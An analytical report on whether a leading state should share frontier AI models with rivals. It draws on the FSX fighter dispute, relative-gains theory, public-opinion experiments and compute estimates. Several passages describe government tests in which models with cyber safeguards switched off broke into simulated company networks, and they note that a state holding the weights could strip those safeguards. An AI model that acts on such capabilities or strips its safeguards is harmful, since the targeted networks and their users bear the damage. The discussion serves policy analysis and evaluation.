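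President George H. W. Bush ordered a review in February. Some officials wanted to cancel the agreement and others wanted to leave it unchanged, but Bush chose to keep it and ask Japan for "clarifications". Japan gave way in late April.

| | November 1988 | April 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of development work | 40% | About 40%, now binding |
| American share of production work | 35–45% | About 40%, now binding |
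| Japanese technology for the United States | Free if derived from the F-16, otherwise under licence | The same, with specific technologies named and conditions of access set |
| Limits on American technology for Japan | Few, apart from Pentagon review of software source code | Export controls, with American experts reviewing requests for data |

The work shares changed only slightly. The export controls were a much larger change, because Washington had developed such controls for use against the Soviet bloc. Congress then passed a resolution, sponsored by Senator Robert Byrd, that attached further conditions. Bush vetoed it, his opponents failed to override him, and development began in April 1990, almost a year and a half after the original agreement.

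### What Washington withheld

The American contribution included more than 10,500 documents and drawings on the F-16. The Air Force released 92 per cent of them, withheld 5 per cent and insisted on changes to another 2 per cent. When Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the lead company, asked again in September 1990 for 250 of the documents it had been refused, the Air Force turned down 78 per cent of the request. Its reviewers were supposed to hold back anything that might harm national security or "provide Japan with a technology advantage". The second criterion is a relative gains test, which officials applied to individual documents even though Japan was an ally.

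The percentages understate the restrictions because American officials withheld some of the most valuable material. They guarded the source code for the flight-control and fire-control computers especially closely, and deleted critical parts before releasing any of it. General Dynamics engineers working in Japan had to pass on their skills without revealing, even in conversation, anything the Air Force had refused to release, and engineers on both sides thought the rules were too strict. American companies that wanted to supply parts needed licences to present technical details. The State Department normally sent about a fifth of such applications to the Pentagon for review, but it sent all 141 FSX applications between January 1988 and March 1991.

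Concern about Japan's gains thus changed the terms of the deal but did not stop it. This was possible because the Air Force could separate the aircraft documents it would share from those it would withhold. A leader in AI could divide up its training methods in the same way, but it could hardly do so with a file of model weights.

### Who gained in the end

The Pentagon had negotiated for a "minimally modified" F-16, but Lorell describes how it turned into a virtually all-new fighter, developed mostly by Japanese industry. Japanese engineers had never wanted a joint project. Once their government accepted one, they changed as much of the F-16 design as they could and kept control of the work. Japan developed its own flight-control software, and the project's costs and schedule grew. The fighter first flew in 1995 and entered service as the Mitsubishi F-2.

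The Pentagon had hoped that giving Japan the F-16 data would discourage it from developing its own technology. Congress and the Commerce Department restricted the data, which gave Japan more reason to do so. Lorell regards this conflict as one of five main errors in American policy. Lieshout's complaint about Grieco's formula also applies to the deal's critics. They compared the deal with a world in which Japan made no progress, when the real alternative was that Japan would build more for itself.

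Lorell concluded that the FSX would do little for Japan's commercial aircraft industry, which was the gain critics had worried about, but would greatly increase its ability to develop military aircraft. Mitsubishi later tried to build a regional airliner and cancelled it in 2023, which supports his view of the commercial effect. He also thought American officials had underestimated Japanese military technology and so expected too little in return. In fact, the United States received Mitsubishi's data on how to make the composite wing and arranged to buy modules of the Japanese radar for testing.

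His account deserves some caution because the US Air Force paid for the research and the Pentagon had negotiated the original deal that the critics attacked. The history also stops in 1993, before the aircraft flew. But it is based on interviews with scores of American officials, as well as Japanese officials and engineers from both countries' companies, and his verdict on the Pentagon is unflattering.

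### Was it really about relative gains?

Nobody in Washington expected a war with Japan, so the FSX dispute seems to support Grieco's view that states worry about a partner's larger gain even when force is not a realistic danger. It also gives some reason to doubt that the United States would readily share AI with an ally such as Britain, since an ally with a strong AI industry of its own might face some of the treatment that Japan did.

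But the critics mainly feared that Japan would one day take sales from Boeing. Lost sales are an absolute loss, which a government would want to avoid even if it cared nothing about Japan's relative position. A cleaner test would be a deal that helped Japan take customers only from Airbus, Boeing's European competitor, because opposition to it would be much harder to explain without relative gains concerns. Washington's motive would be similarly unclear if it refused to share AI with a country whose companies compete with American ones.

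Domestic politics explains part of the dispute. General Dynamics stood to profit, so the dispute was not simply industry lobbying against a foreign competitor. The Commerce Department had wanted a say in military technology agreements since at least 1981, and the FSX gave it an opportunity. Once it had one, it joined only in particularly important decisions about what to release and left the rest to the Air Force and other Pentagon offices. Members of Congress were also under pressure over the trade deficit with Japan. All of this would have made the FSX a target even if officials had cared little about Japan's gains in themselves, but it does not explain why arguments about those gains persuaded so many people.

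Some critics also feared cheating. Heinz suggested that Japan might let the technology reach hostile states, and cited reports that a Mitsubishi company had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant. A Toshiba subsidiary's illegal sales to the Soviet Union had caused a scandal two years earlier. The demands for guaranteed work and Japanese technology are what Fearon would expect from a government bargaining for better terms. The Air Force's document rule is the hardest evidence to explain as bargaining, because the United States got nothing in return for withholding a drawing.

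The political scientist Michael Mastanduno compared the FSX with two other disputes between the United States and Japan from the same period, over satellites and high-definition television. Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, quote his 1991 conclusion that there were "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in how Washington made policy. The concern arose in all three disputes but affected the results to different degrees. Washington imposed controls on the FSX and pressed Japan to open its government's satellite purchases to foreign companies, which Japan agreed to do in 1990. On high-definition television, the Bush administration rejected American companies' requests for public money to catch up with Japan.

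Washington probably responded differently because it could address the fighter and the satellites by making demands on Japan, while television would have required it to subsidise an industry at home, which many of Bush's advisers opposed on principle. A government can therefore worry about a rival's gains and still do nothing if the remedy conflicts with its other beliefs. Refusing to share AI is an easy remedy by this standard, because it needs neither a subsidy nor the rival's consent.

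### Japan's own priorities

Heginbotham and Samuels (1996), in *Mercantile Realism and Japanese Foreign Policy*, found that Japan was far more sensitive to relative gains in its dealings with the United States, which protected it, and with the distant democracies of western Europe than in its dealings with China. If fear of attack caused concern about relative gains, Japan should have worried most about China.

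China was Japan's most important potential military challenger. Between 1984 and 1993, its fleet of larger warships grew from 36 to 56, while Japan's fell from 63 to 62. Yet Japan was China's largest trading partner (excluding Hong Kong, which mostly re-exported other countries' goods) and gave it more aid than any other country did. In December 1994, Japan announced that it would increase this aid by more than 40 per cent. After a Chinese nuclear test the following May, Japan suspended planned increases in grants, which made up only a quarter of the total, but kept its much larger loan programme, worth $6 billion.

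Japan was much less open to friendly countries. Less than 0.1 per cent of all investment in Japan between 1982 and 1992 came from abroad. Germany had the next lowest share among the seven leading industrial democracies, and its share was more than ten times as high. Japanese rules and business practices also kept out many American and European manufactured goods.

Heginbotham and Samuels explain this with what they call "mercantile realism". On this view, states compete for relative power, but some see technology and industry as its main sources and will even give up some military security to protect them. American and European companies could threaten Japan's position in advanced industries, but Chinese companies in the early 1990s could not.

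A simpler explanation is that Japanese manufacturers wanted protection from their strongest competitors and a share of a fast-growing Chinese market. Heginbotham and Samuels tested two kinds of realism against each other and left the alternatives to later research, so their evidence cannot rule out this explanation. Under either explanation, the evidence counts against the assumption that a state guards its gains most closely from whoever could attack it. Today China is both a military rival of the United States and its main competitor in AI, so military and mercantile realists would both expect Washington to refuse to share. They would disagree about allies with competitive AI companies and about military rivals with little or no AI industry.

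### Experiments on trade

Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the US-China trade war. They randomly assigned respondents to eight groups. Half the groups read about an American proposal to remove limits on imports, which would make citizens of both countries better off. The others read about a proposal to impose limits, which would help Americans and hurt the other country's citizens. The other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X".

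Half the respondents then learned that the foreigners would gain significantly more than the Americans (if the proposal removed limits) or lose significantly more than the Americans gained (if it imposed limits). All respondents rated the proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Other country | Average support without the extra fact | Average support with it | Change |
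|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain) | China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits (both gain) | Country X | 4.89 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (US gains, partner loses) | China | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| Impose limits (US gains, partner loses) | Country X | 3.38 | 2.58 | −0.80 |

The share of people who supported removing limits on Chinese imports fell by about 11 percentage points when China gained more than their own country. The drop for Country X was smaller and could be due to chance. Yeung and Quek lean toward the view that rivalry makes people more sensitive to relative gains, because nationalists reacted especially strongly to China. But the two drops differ by 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 0.26 on the published figures, so this comparison alone is not enough to show that rivalry has this effect.

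Respondents who learned that China would gain more still rated the proposal 3.69 on average, above the midpoint of 3. Concern about relative gains reduced support for the deal, and it similarly made the FSX agreement stricter without ending it.

The lower half of the table shows that support for the import limits fell when respondents learned that the limits would hurt China badly. This is more surprising, because a person who cared only about the gap between the two countries should have liked the limits more. In written explanations, the share of respondents who mentioned concern for other people rose by 16 percentage points when the country was China, and the share who gave self-interested reasons fell by the same amount. Many said that they did not want to make anyone suffer. Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the result, because respondents mentioned it no more often after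 learning about the harm.

Sharing an AI model resembles the cases in the upper half of the table. Refusing to share would leave the other country where it was, so people might not feel guilty about refusing, and relative gains could have their full effect. Restrictions on chip exports are closer to the lower half, because they take away something the other country could otherwise buy. If attitudes to trade carry over to AI, Americans should object more to harming China's AI industry than to declining to help it.

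The experiment cannot show why respondents disliked the unequal gains. They may have feared what China would do with its larger share, or they may have found the split unfair, as people often do even when power is not at stake. The wording may have encouraged the second reaction, since it described the welfare of Chinese citizens and not the power of the Chinese state.

### Who the partner is

Earlier experiments gave mixed results, partly because they asked different questions. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that concern about relative gains varied with the person, the opponent and the situation, and that many people followed other rules, such as dividing gains equally. In the version Yeung and Quek describe, students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia considered a trade agreement with small gains for the United States and large gains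 for another country. They were more willing to accept it if that country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan.

Japan was an ally and Russia a former enemy with a large nuclear arsenal, so economic competition explains this order better than military danger does. It also better explains the FSX dispute. But every version of the question gave the other country the larger gain, so the experiment measured feelings about different partners rather than the effect of unequal gains.

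Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) used twelve scenarios that varied how the gains were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for restricting trade was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy. Many respondents reasoned much as Grieco's conditions for a high k would predict.

Mutz and Kim (2017) found almost the opposite in a national sample. They held constant the number of jobs a trade policy would bring to the United States and varied whether the trading partner gained or lost jobs. On average this made no difference, and people supported the policy as long as it created American jobs. But people who preferred some groups to dominate others, or who thought one country's job gains were another's losses, objected when the partner gained too.

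Yeung and Quek suggest that two reactions cancelled each other out in that experiment. When the partner lost jobs, respondents may have liked the larger American advantage but disliked the harm to the partner. This is plausible and fits their own results, but the experiments also differed in other ways. People react especially strongly to the mention of jobs, and that reaction may have outweighed everything else.

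### Opinion on AI and China

No published survey appears to have asked Americans whether they would share frontier AI with a rival, though polls in 2026 asked related questions. In a Politico poll that September, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Many, particularly Trump voters, wanted to keep the American lead.

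General attitudes to China were warmer. In a July survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 57 per cent favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, and 40 per cent preferred to limit the growth of its power (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026). In the same survey, 63 per cent of Republicans who supported Trump's MAGA movement wanted to limit China's power, while 57 per cent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. A Brookings Institution survey published on 5 December found a similar division, with Democrats favouring cooperation and Republicans wanting to preserve the American advantage (EconoTimes, *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, 2026).

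The 57 per cent figure does not show support for sharing AI, because "friendly cooperation" could mean student exchanges or soybean trade. People also disagree about which country leads in AI. In a Pew survey that Seth (2026) describes in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, more than a third of Americans named China. Someone who believes China is ahead might expect the United States to gain more from sharing, and could support it out of the same concern for relative gains that would lead another person to oppose it.

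Citizens also don't make these decisions. Respondents in an experiment learn exactly who will gain more, while governments have to estimate it, and the FSX critics estimated it badly. Officials also hear from companies and the armed forces, know things the public does not, and may care more about power than about anyone's welfare. Public opinion can still limit what they do. A treaty on sharing AI would need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and opponents could easily attack a deal that seemed to favour China. But the public mostly learns from politicians who gains from a deal. In 1989 Heinz and the Pentagon described the same agreement in opposite terms, and voters had no simple way to check which was right.

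## Can shared AI be turned into military advantage?

Convertibility is how far, how fast and at what cost a state can turn a gain into military or coercive power. Almost seven years passed between the FSX agreement and the new fighter's first flight, although Japan already had skilled engineers and aircraft factories. A trained AI model needs no factory, so a rival could put a shared one to military use much sooner, though the speed would depend on the use. A state might use the model to break into computer networks within days, but would need many years to re-equip an air force around it.

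### Five steps from a file to a military effect

A recipient has to complete five steps before a shared model changes what its armed forces can do. The times below are rough because no government has publicly completed all five.

| Step | What the recipient must supply | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the weights | Storage and a secure connection | Hours |
| Run the model | Chips, electricity and software that suits the chips | Days or weeks with spare chips, years if it has to make them |
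| Adapt the model | Military data, engineers and realistic tests | Weeks to months |
| Build it into the forces | Equipment, secure networks, trained staff and new procedures | Weeks for a hacking unit, years for ships and aircraft |
| Use it | A target, an order, and people or weapons to act on the output | Hours to days, once there is an opportunity |

A model built for American chips may run badly on Chinese ones at first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI and computing power, has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Adapting the model to military use takes longer than getting it to run. A model trained mostly on public text contains plenty of general information about war, but not the recipient's own radar recordings or secret plans. Engineers have to supply these and then test whether the model's answers are reliable enough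 to act on.

Giving up a lead of a few months matters most when the laggard can quickly turn the shared model into a military capability. Suppose the laggard would build an equivalent model in 5 months anyway, and needs 36 months to fit AI into its air defences. If it can start that work with a weaker model, it finishes in month 36 with or without the leader's help. If it has to wait for the better model, the transfer brings the finish forward from month 41 to month 36. But for a use that takes only a week to prepare, the transfer gives the laggard a new ability five months early, and the leader may have no defence ready.

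### What the leader keeps after handing over a copy

Suppose both states have the same model, but the leader has enough inference compute to run 10,000 copies at once and the laggard has enough to run 1,000. A job that takes a million hours of work, such as checking a country's most important software for flaws, would take the leader 100 hours, or about four days, and the laggard 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Sharing the weights would narrow the leader's advantage, but the leader would still have more than five weeks to act on the complete results before the laggard had them.

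This example favors the leader because the job divides perfectly among the copies. Research often doesn't divide so well, since copies may repeat one another's work or wait for the same experiment. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, ten times as many copies produce only about 3.2 times as much. If one copy can do the whole job in an afternoon, extra copies don't help.

The real ratio of American to Chinese AI computing capacity is not far from ten to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's estimate that 72 per cent of global AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The estimate is based on where chips are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

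Even the country with less computing power could run a very large number of copies. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents new hardware could run, based on projected shipments of memory for AI chips from 2025 to 2027. Running the most capable current models nonstop, this hardware could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If each country's present share of computing power held, the United States would have the equivalent of about 100 million to 500 million workers, and China 14 million to 70 million, compared with about 2 million people in China's armed forces. Most of the chips would do civilian work, but the military could probably get all the copies it needed for planning or hacking. The leader's advantage in computing would matter more in science and industry, where there is always more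 work to do.

The gap in copies may also be wider than the gap in raw computing power. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power grew only 2.6 times over the same period. Newer chips run agents more efficiently, so a state that must rely on older ones misses much of the improvement.

If the laggard's capacity did grow 4.6 times a year, it would reach the leader's present level in about 18 months, though the leader's capacity would also have grown by then. China is unlikely to keep up that pace with its own chips. Huawei, its leading AI chip designer, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. According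 to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, and will have that of 141,000 in early 2028.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A leading state that shared model weights but continued to withhold advanced chips would therefore keep much of its advantage for several years.

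### Breaking into networks

Cyberattacks are the clearest case in which shared AI could quickly be turned into military advantage. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which the model attacks a simulated company network that is small and weakly defended. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI estimated that the task would take a person 20 hours.

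AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

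| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. The results therefore show what a state could do with the weights, since it could remove the safeguards itself, but not what an ordinary customer could do. A leading state could keep the safeguards on if it ran the model on its own computers and let a rival use it over the internet.

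The network had no active defenders to notice an intruder, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Real defences may also be stronger. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on tests against real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39 per cent of hard challenges and none in the hardest category. Besides breaking into a network, a military attacker has to know which systems matter, stay hidden until the right moment, and have something useful to do once inside.

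Extra inference compute would protect the leader very little here. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a thousand such attacks would total $168,000, which almost any government could afford. If only a few hundred of the other side's networks matter in a crisis, 1,000 copies can attack all of them at once, and the leader gains nothing from running 9,000 more. Checking its own networks for flaws before the handover would help the leader more, but owners of old equipment may take years to fix them.

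A state that is behind in AI may not need a rival's technology for long. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that such models trail closed ones by four to five months in cyber performance, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

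### Finding weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages, payments and software updates secure, so a state that could break it would gain a military and intelligence advantage without building new weapons. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government before telling the public.

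The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

A discovery like this is hard to fit into the five steps, because it can be useful to a state that never receives the model. Finding a weakness may take a great deal of computing, but a short document can describe it. The leader's advantage then shrinks as its rival changes its cryptography, and ends once the rival has switched to safer standards or found the same weakness.

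Sharing the models would help the rival make the same discovery, though nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power or human guidance it took. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others may soon follow, and the statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones. In that case, refusing to share would give defenders some useful time but would not keep the secret for good. Washington has publicly urged a faster move to the new standards, so China can act on the advice too. Grieco's leading state might object to improving a rival's defences, but it could hardly persuade thousands of its own companies to change their systems in secret.

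### Spreading AI through an economy and an army

Other military gains need much more than a model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through their whole economy. He considered this more important than inventing the technology first or dominating the industry that makes it. The United States overtook Britain before the First World War even though Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time. In Ding's account, the decisive American strength was a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine-made, interchangeable parts to one industry after another. Japan led in several areas of electronics in the 1980s, but the United States used computers more widely.

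On this argument, a state that receives the weights of a frontier model has the invention but lacks most of the benefit, because it also needs people in thousands of firms who can find uses for the model and reorganise work around it. Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), with electricity as their main case. They expected a general-purpose technology to change many parts of military life, but only after a delay, and to favour states with a strong civilian industry in that technology.

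Recent American experience suggests that access to frontier models isn't enough to give a military an advantage. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the deadline. In 2025 the Pentagon also gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a tiny share of its yearly budget of more than $800 billion. The United States had the best models in the world throughout this period, so lack of access to models can't have held its forces back.

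Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest a way to shorten the delay. In war, people learn how to use equipment under real conditions and get round an enemy's countermeasures, which they could not learn from openly available AI. Kempkey et al. think that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. But they also describe how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are already exchanging military knowledge. China could learn from Russia's war in Ukraine how to use AI in combat, and a leader would not prevent that by withholding its models.

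Ding's theory has two weaknesses as a guide to AI. His evidence comes from three industrial revolutions, too few to show that the pattern will hold again. More importantly, earlier technologies depended on engineers to spread, and AI agents can do some of that work. A coding agent, for example, can already rewrite much of the software in a factory. This would shorten the delay without removing it, since armies would still have to buy equipment and retrain soldiers.

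It is also unclear which country would gain more from a shared model over ten or twenty years. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. But in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, thinks that if China can buy advanced American chips, its companies could gain ground in applying AI to machines, factories and infrastructure while American companies stay ahead in the most advanced services. If so, the same model might add more to China's industrial power than to America's, and America's larger stock of chips would only partly make up for the difference.

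### The dispute over a decisive advantage

All this assumes that AI adds to military power gradually. Some writers expect it to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, in which case the leader would risk far more by sharing it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes how this could happen. If its lead compounded, the leading state might use its AI to design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or run very effective influence campaigns abroad. In the most extreme case, it could also overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

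Patell and Guest are far from sure that any of this is possible. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept, which is technically demanding. Suppose a rival has 200 usable warheads. An AI-assisted first strike destroys 98 per cent of them, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.2 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance that none does is 0.998 to the power of 200, or about 67 per cent. Even with a success rate that no military has come near, the attacker would still have about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. To cut that risk to 1 per cent, it would have to reduce each warhead's chance of getting through to about 1 in 20,000.

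The calculation treats each warhead separately, but a single surviving submarine could launch dozens. The attacker also could not test its plan against the real target beforehand. Those who believe in a decisive advantage might argue that the leader could win without striking, either through economic growth and political pressure or by gradually building defences that nobody could overcome. That would take much longer and give rivals time to catch up or build more missiles.

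Kahl also doubts that there will be a single winner, because he sees separate contests over models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in physical systems, including military platforms. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. He expects the United States and China each to lead in some of them, which he calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. His account is more convincing for the present than for a future in which AI does most research and engineering, because a lead in models might then carry over to factories and weapons much faster.

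A rival might act on its fears even if the sceptics are right. Patell and Guest point out that a government tempted to attack first would have to believe three things: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the government gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, it sees a 12.5 per cent chance that the United States will threaten its survival in this way.

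Patell and Guest use "restraint" in their title to mean persuading the rival that the United States would not use such power against it. If that lowered the last probability to 10 per cent, the chance of disaster would fall to 2.5 per cent. But they think such a promise would be hard to believe, because a state's aims may change once it has overwhelming power, and a penalty that would deter it now might seem trivial by then. Sharing AI would instead lower the second probability by keeping the rival close behind. This could reduce the chance of disaster by the same amount without requiring the rival to trust anyone's intentions. Patell and Guest mention preserving a balance of AI capabilities as an alternative to restraint, but do not pursue it.

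### Which kinds of sharing each view allows

A leading state that expects a decisive advantage has reason to withhold weights and training methods and to keep rivals out of a joint laboratory. It could still share fixes for dangerous software flaws, or tests that reveal little about how it builds its models. It would have reason to share more only if it feared an attack or losing control of its own AI.

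Kahl's view leaves more room for sharing. He wants Washington to engage China on the risks that both face, and he regards computing power as the largest American advantage. He does not propose giving away weights, but his reasoning implies that a leading state could share an older model fairly safely if it kept its chips. Ding's argument implies that training thousands of a rival's engineers to apply AI could eventually matter more than giving the rival a copy of the latest model. In Powell's terms, none of this should worry the leading state unless the rival could use what it gained to make force worthwhile.

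The cyber results are a reason for caution under all of these views, because the quickest military use of a model needs few chips and no new equipment. The case for caution is strongest for sharing the weights of a current model. If the gap AISI measured still holds, a model about five months old would give China little hacking ability that it could not already download. But AISI based that measurement partly on GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since succeeded at a test that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If developers of downloadable models take a year to match that improvement, a leader would have to wait about that long before sharing.

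## Does uncertainty about the gap make sharing harder?

How long a leader should wait before sharing a model depends on the size of its lead, which nobody knows exactly. The leader also has to guess how much the model would help the laggard, which depends partly on how many chips the laggard has. The laggard may also be hiding a better model than any it has released, in which case it would gain less from the transfer than it appears to.

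### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. It combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was no higher. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a stronger model, and then drops.

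Epoch AI found that in early 2026, downloadable models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind closed ones. The downloadable models include most of the leading Chinese ones, and the closed models include the American frontier. But Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures may differ because progress sped up in 2026, or because one big jump by a closed model added many points to the gap but only a few weeks.

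The American government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in April put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking.

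The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes scores for models rather than estimates of the gap in months. In July it gave Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 57 points and third place. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 and came fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The newer model scored lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, and Kimi K3 scores 44 on the new version, as Schock (2026) reported in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

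| Source | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best downloadable models, early 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 11–12 points on Artificial Analysis' index |

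### Why the estimates differ

The size of the measured gap depends on the test. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5, so the test was too easy to reveal a gap. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview 57. Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis' general index but did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A leader worried about cyberattacks should pay more attention to the hacking result than to the general ranking.

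Developers also choose tests that suit their models. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

Some estimates of the gap are hard to interpret. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro a month later and arrived at the eight-month figure. Without knowing how fast scores usually rise, nobody can tell whether a 2.7 per cent lead represents a week's work or a year's.

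These comparisons cannot count unreleased models. Tang Jie, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), thinks the gap may be widening for this reason, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. An online forum post, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, roughly estimates that the gap between public models was under two months in the spring of 2026. Its estimate rises to about six months when it counts Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February.

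The gap can look smaller when cost is taken into account. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models while costing 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). For a user with a fixed budget, a slightly weaker model that costs much less may be the better choice.

Some Chinese developers may have trained their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, a practice called distillation. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models, and The Decoder saw some support for the accusation in the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3. A distilled model might do well on familiar tasks but badly on those the stronger model refused to perform. The newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation had contributed only a little to Kimi K3. If it contributed a lot, the laggard is weaker on its own than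 its scores suggest and would gain more from a transfer of training methods than the measured gap implies.

### A transfer worth 5 or 25

Even a leader that knew the size of the gap might not know how much a transfer would help the laggard. Suppose a deal gives the leader 10 points and the laggard either 5 or 25, with equal odds. The laggard might gain 5 if it was about to finish a similar model anyway, and 25 if the transfer would save it a year. Under Grieco's formula with k = 1, the deal is worth taking if the laggard gains 5 but not if it gains 25.

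| How the leader judges the deal | Laggard's gain | Leader's utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the average | 15 | 10 − 5 = 5 | Accept |
| By the worst case | 25 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Refuse |

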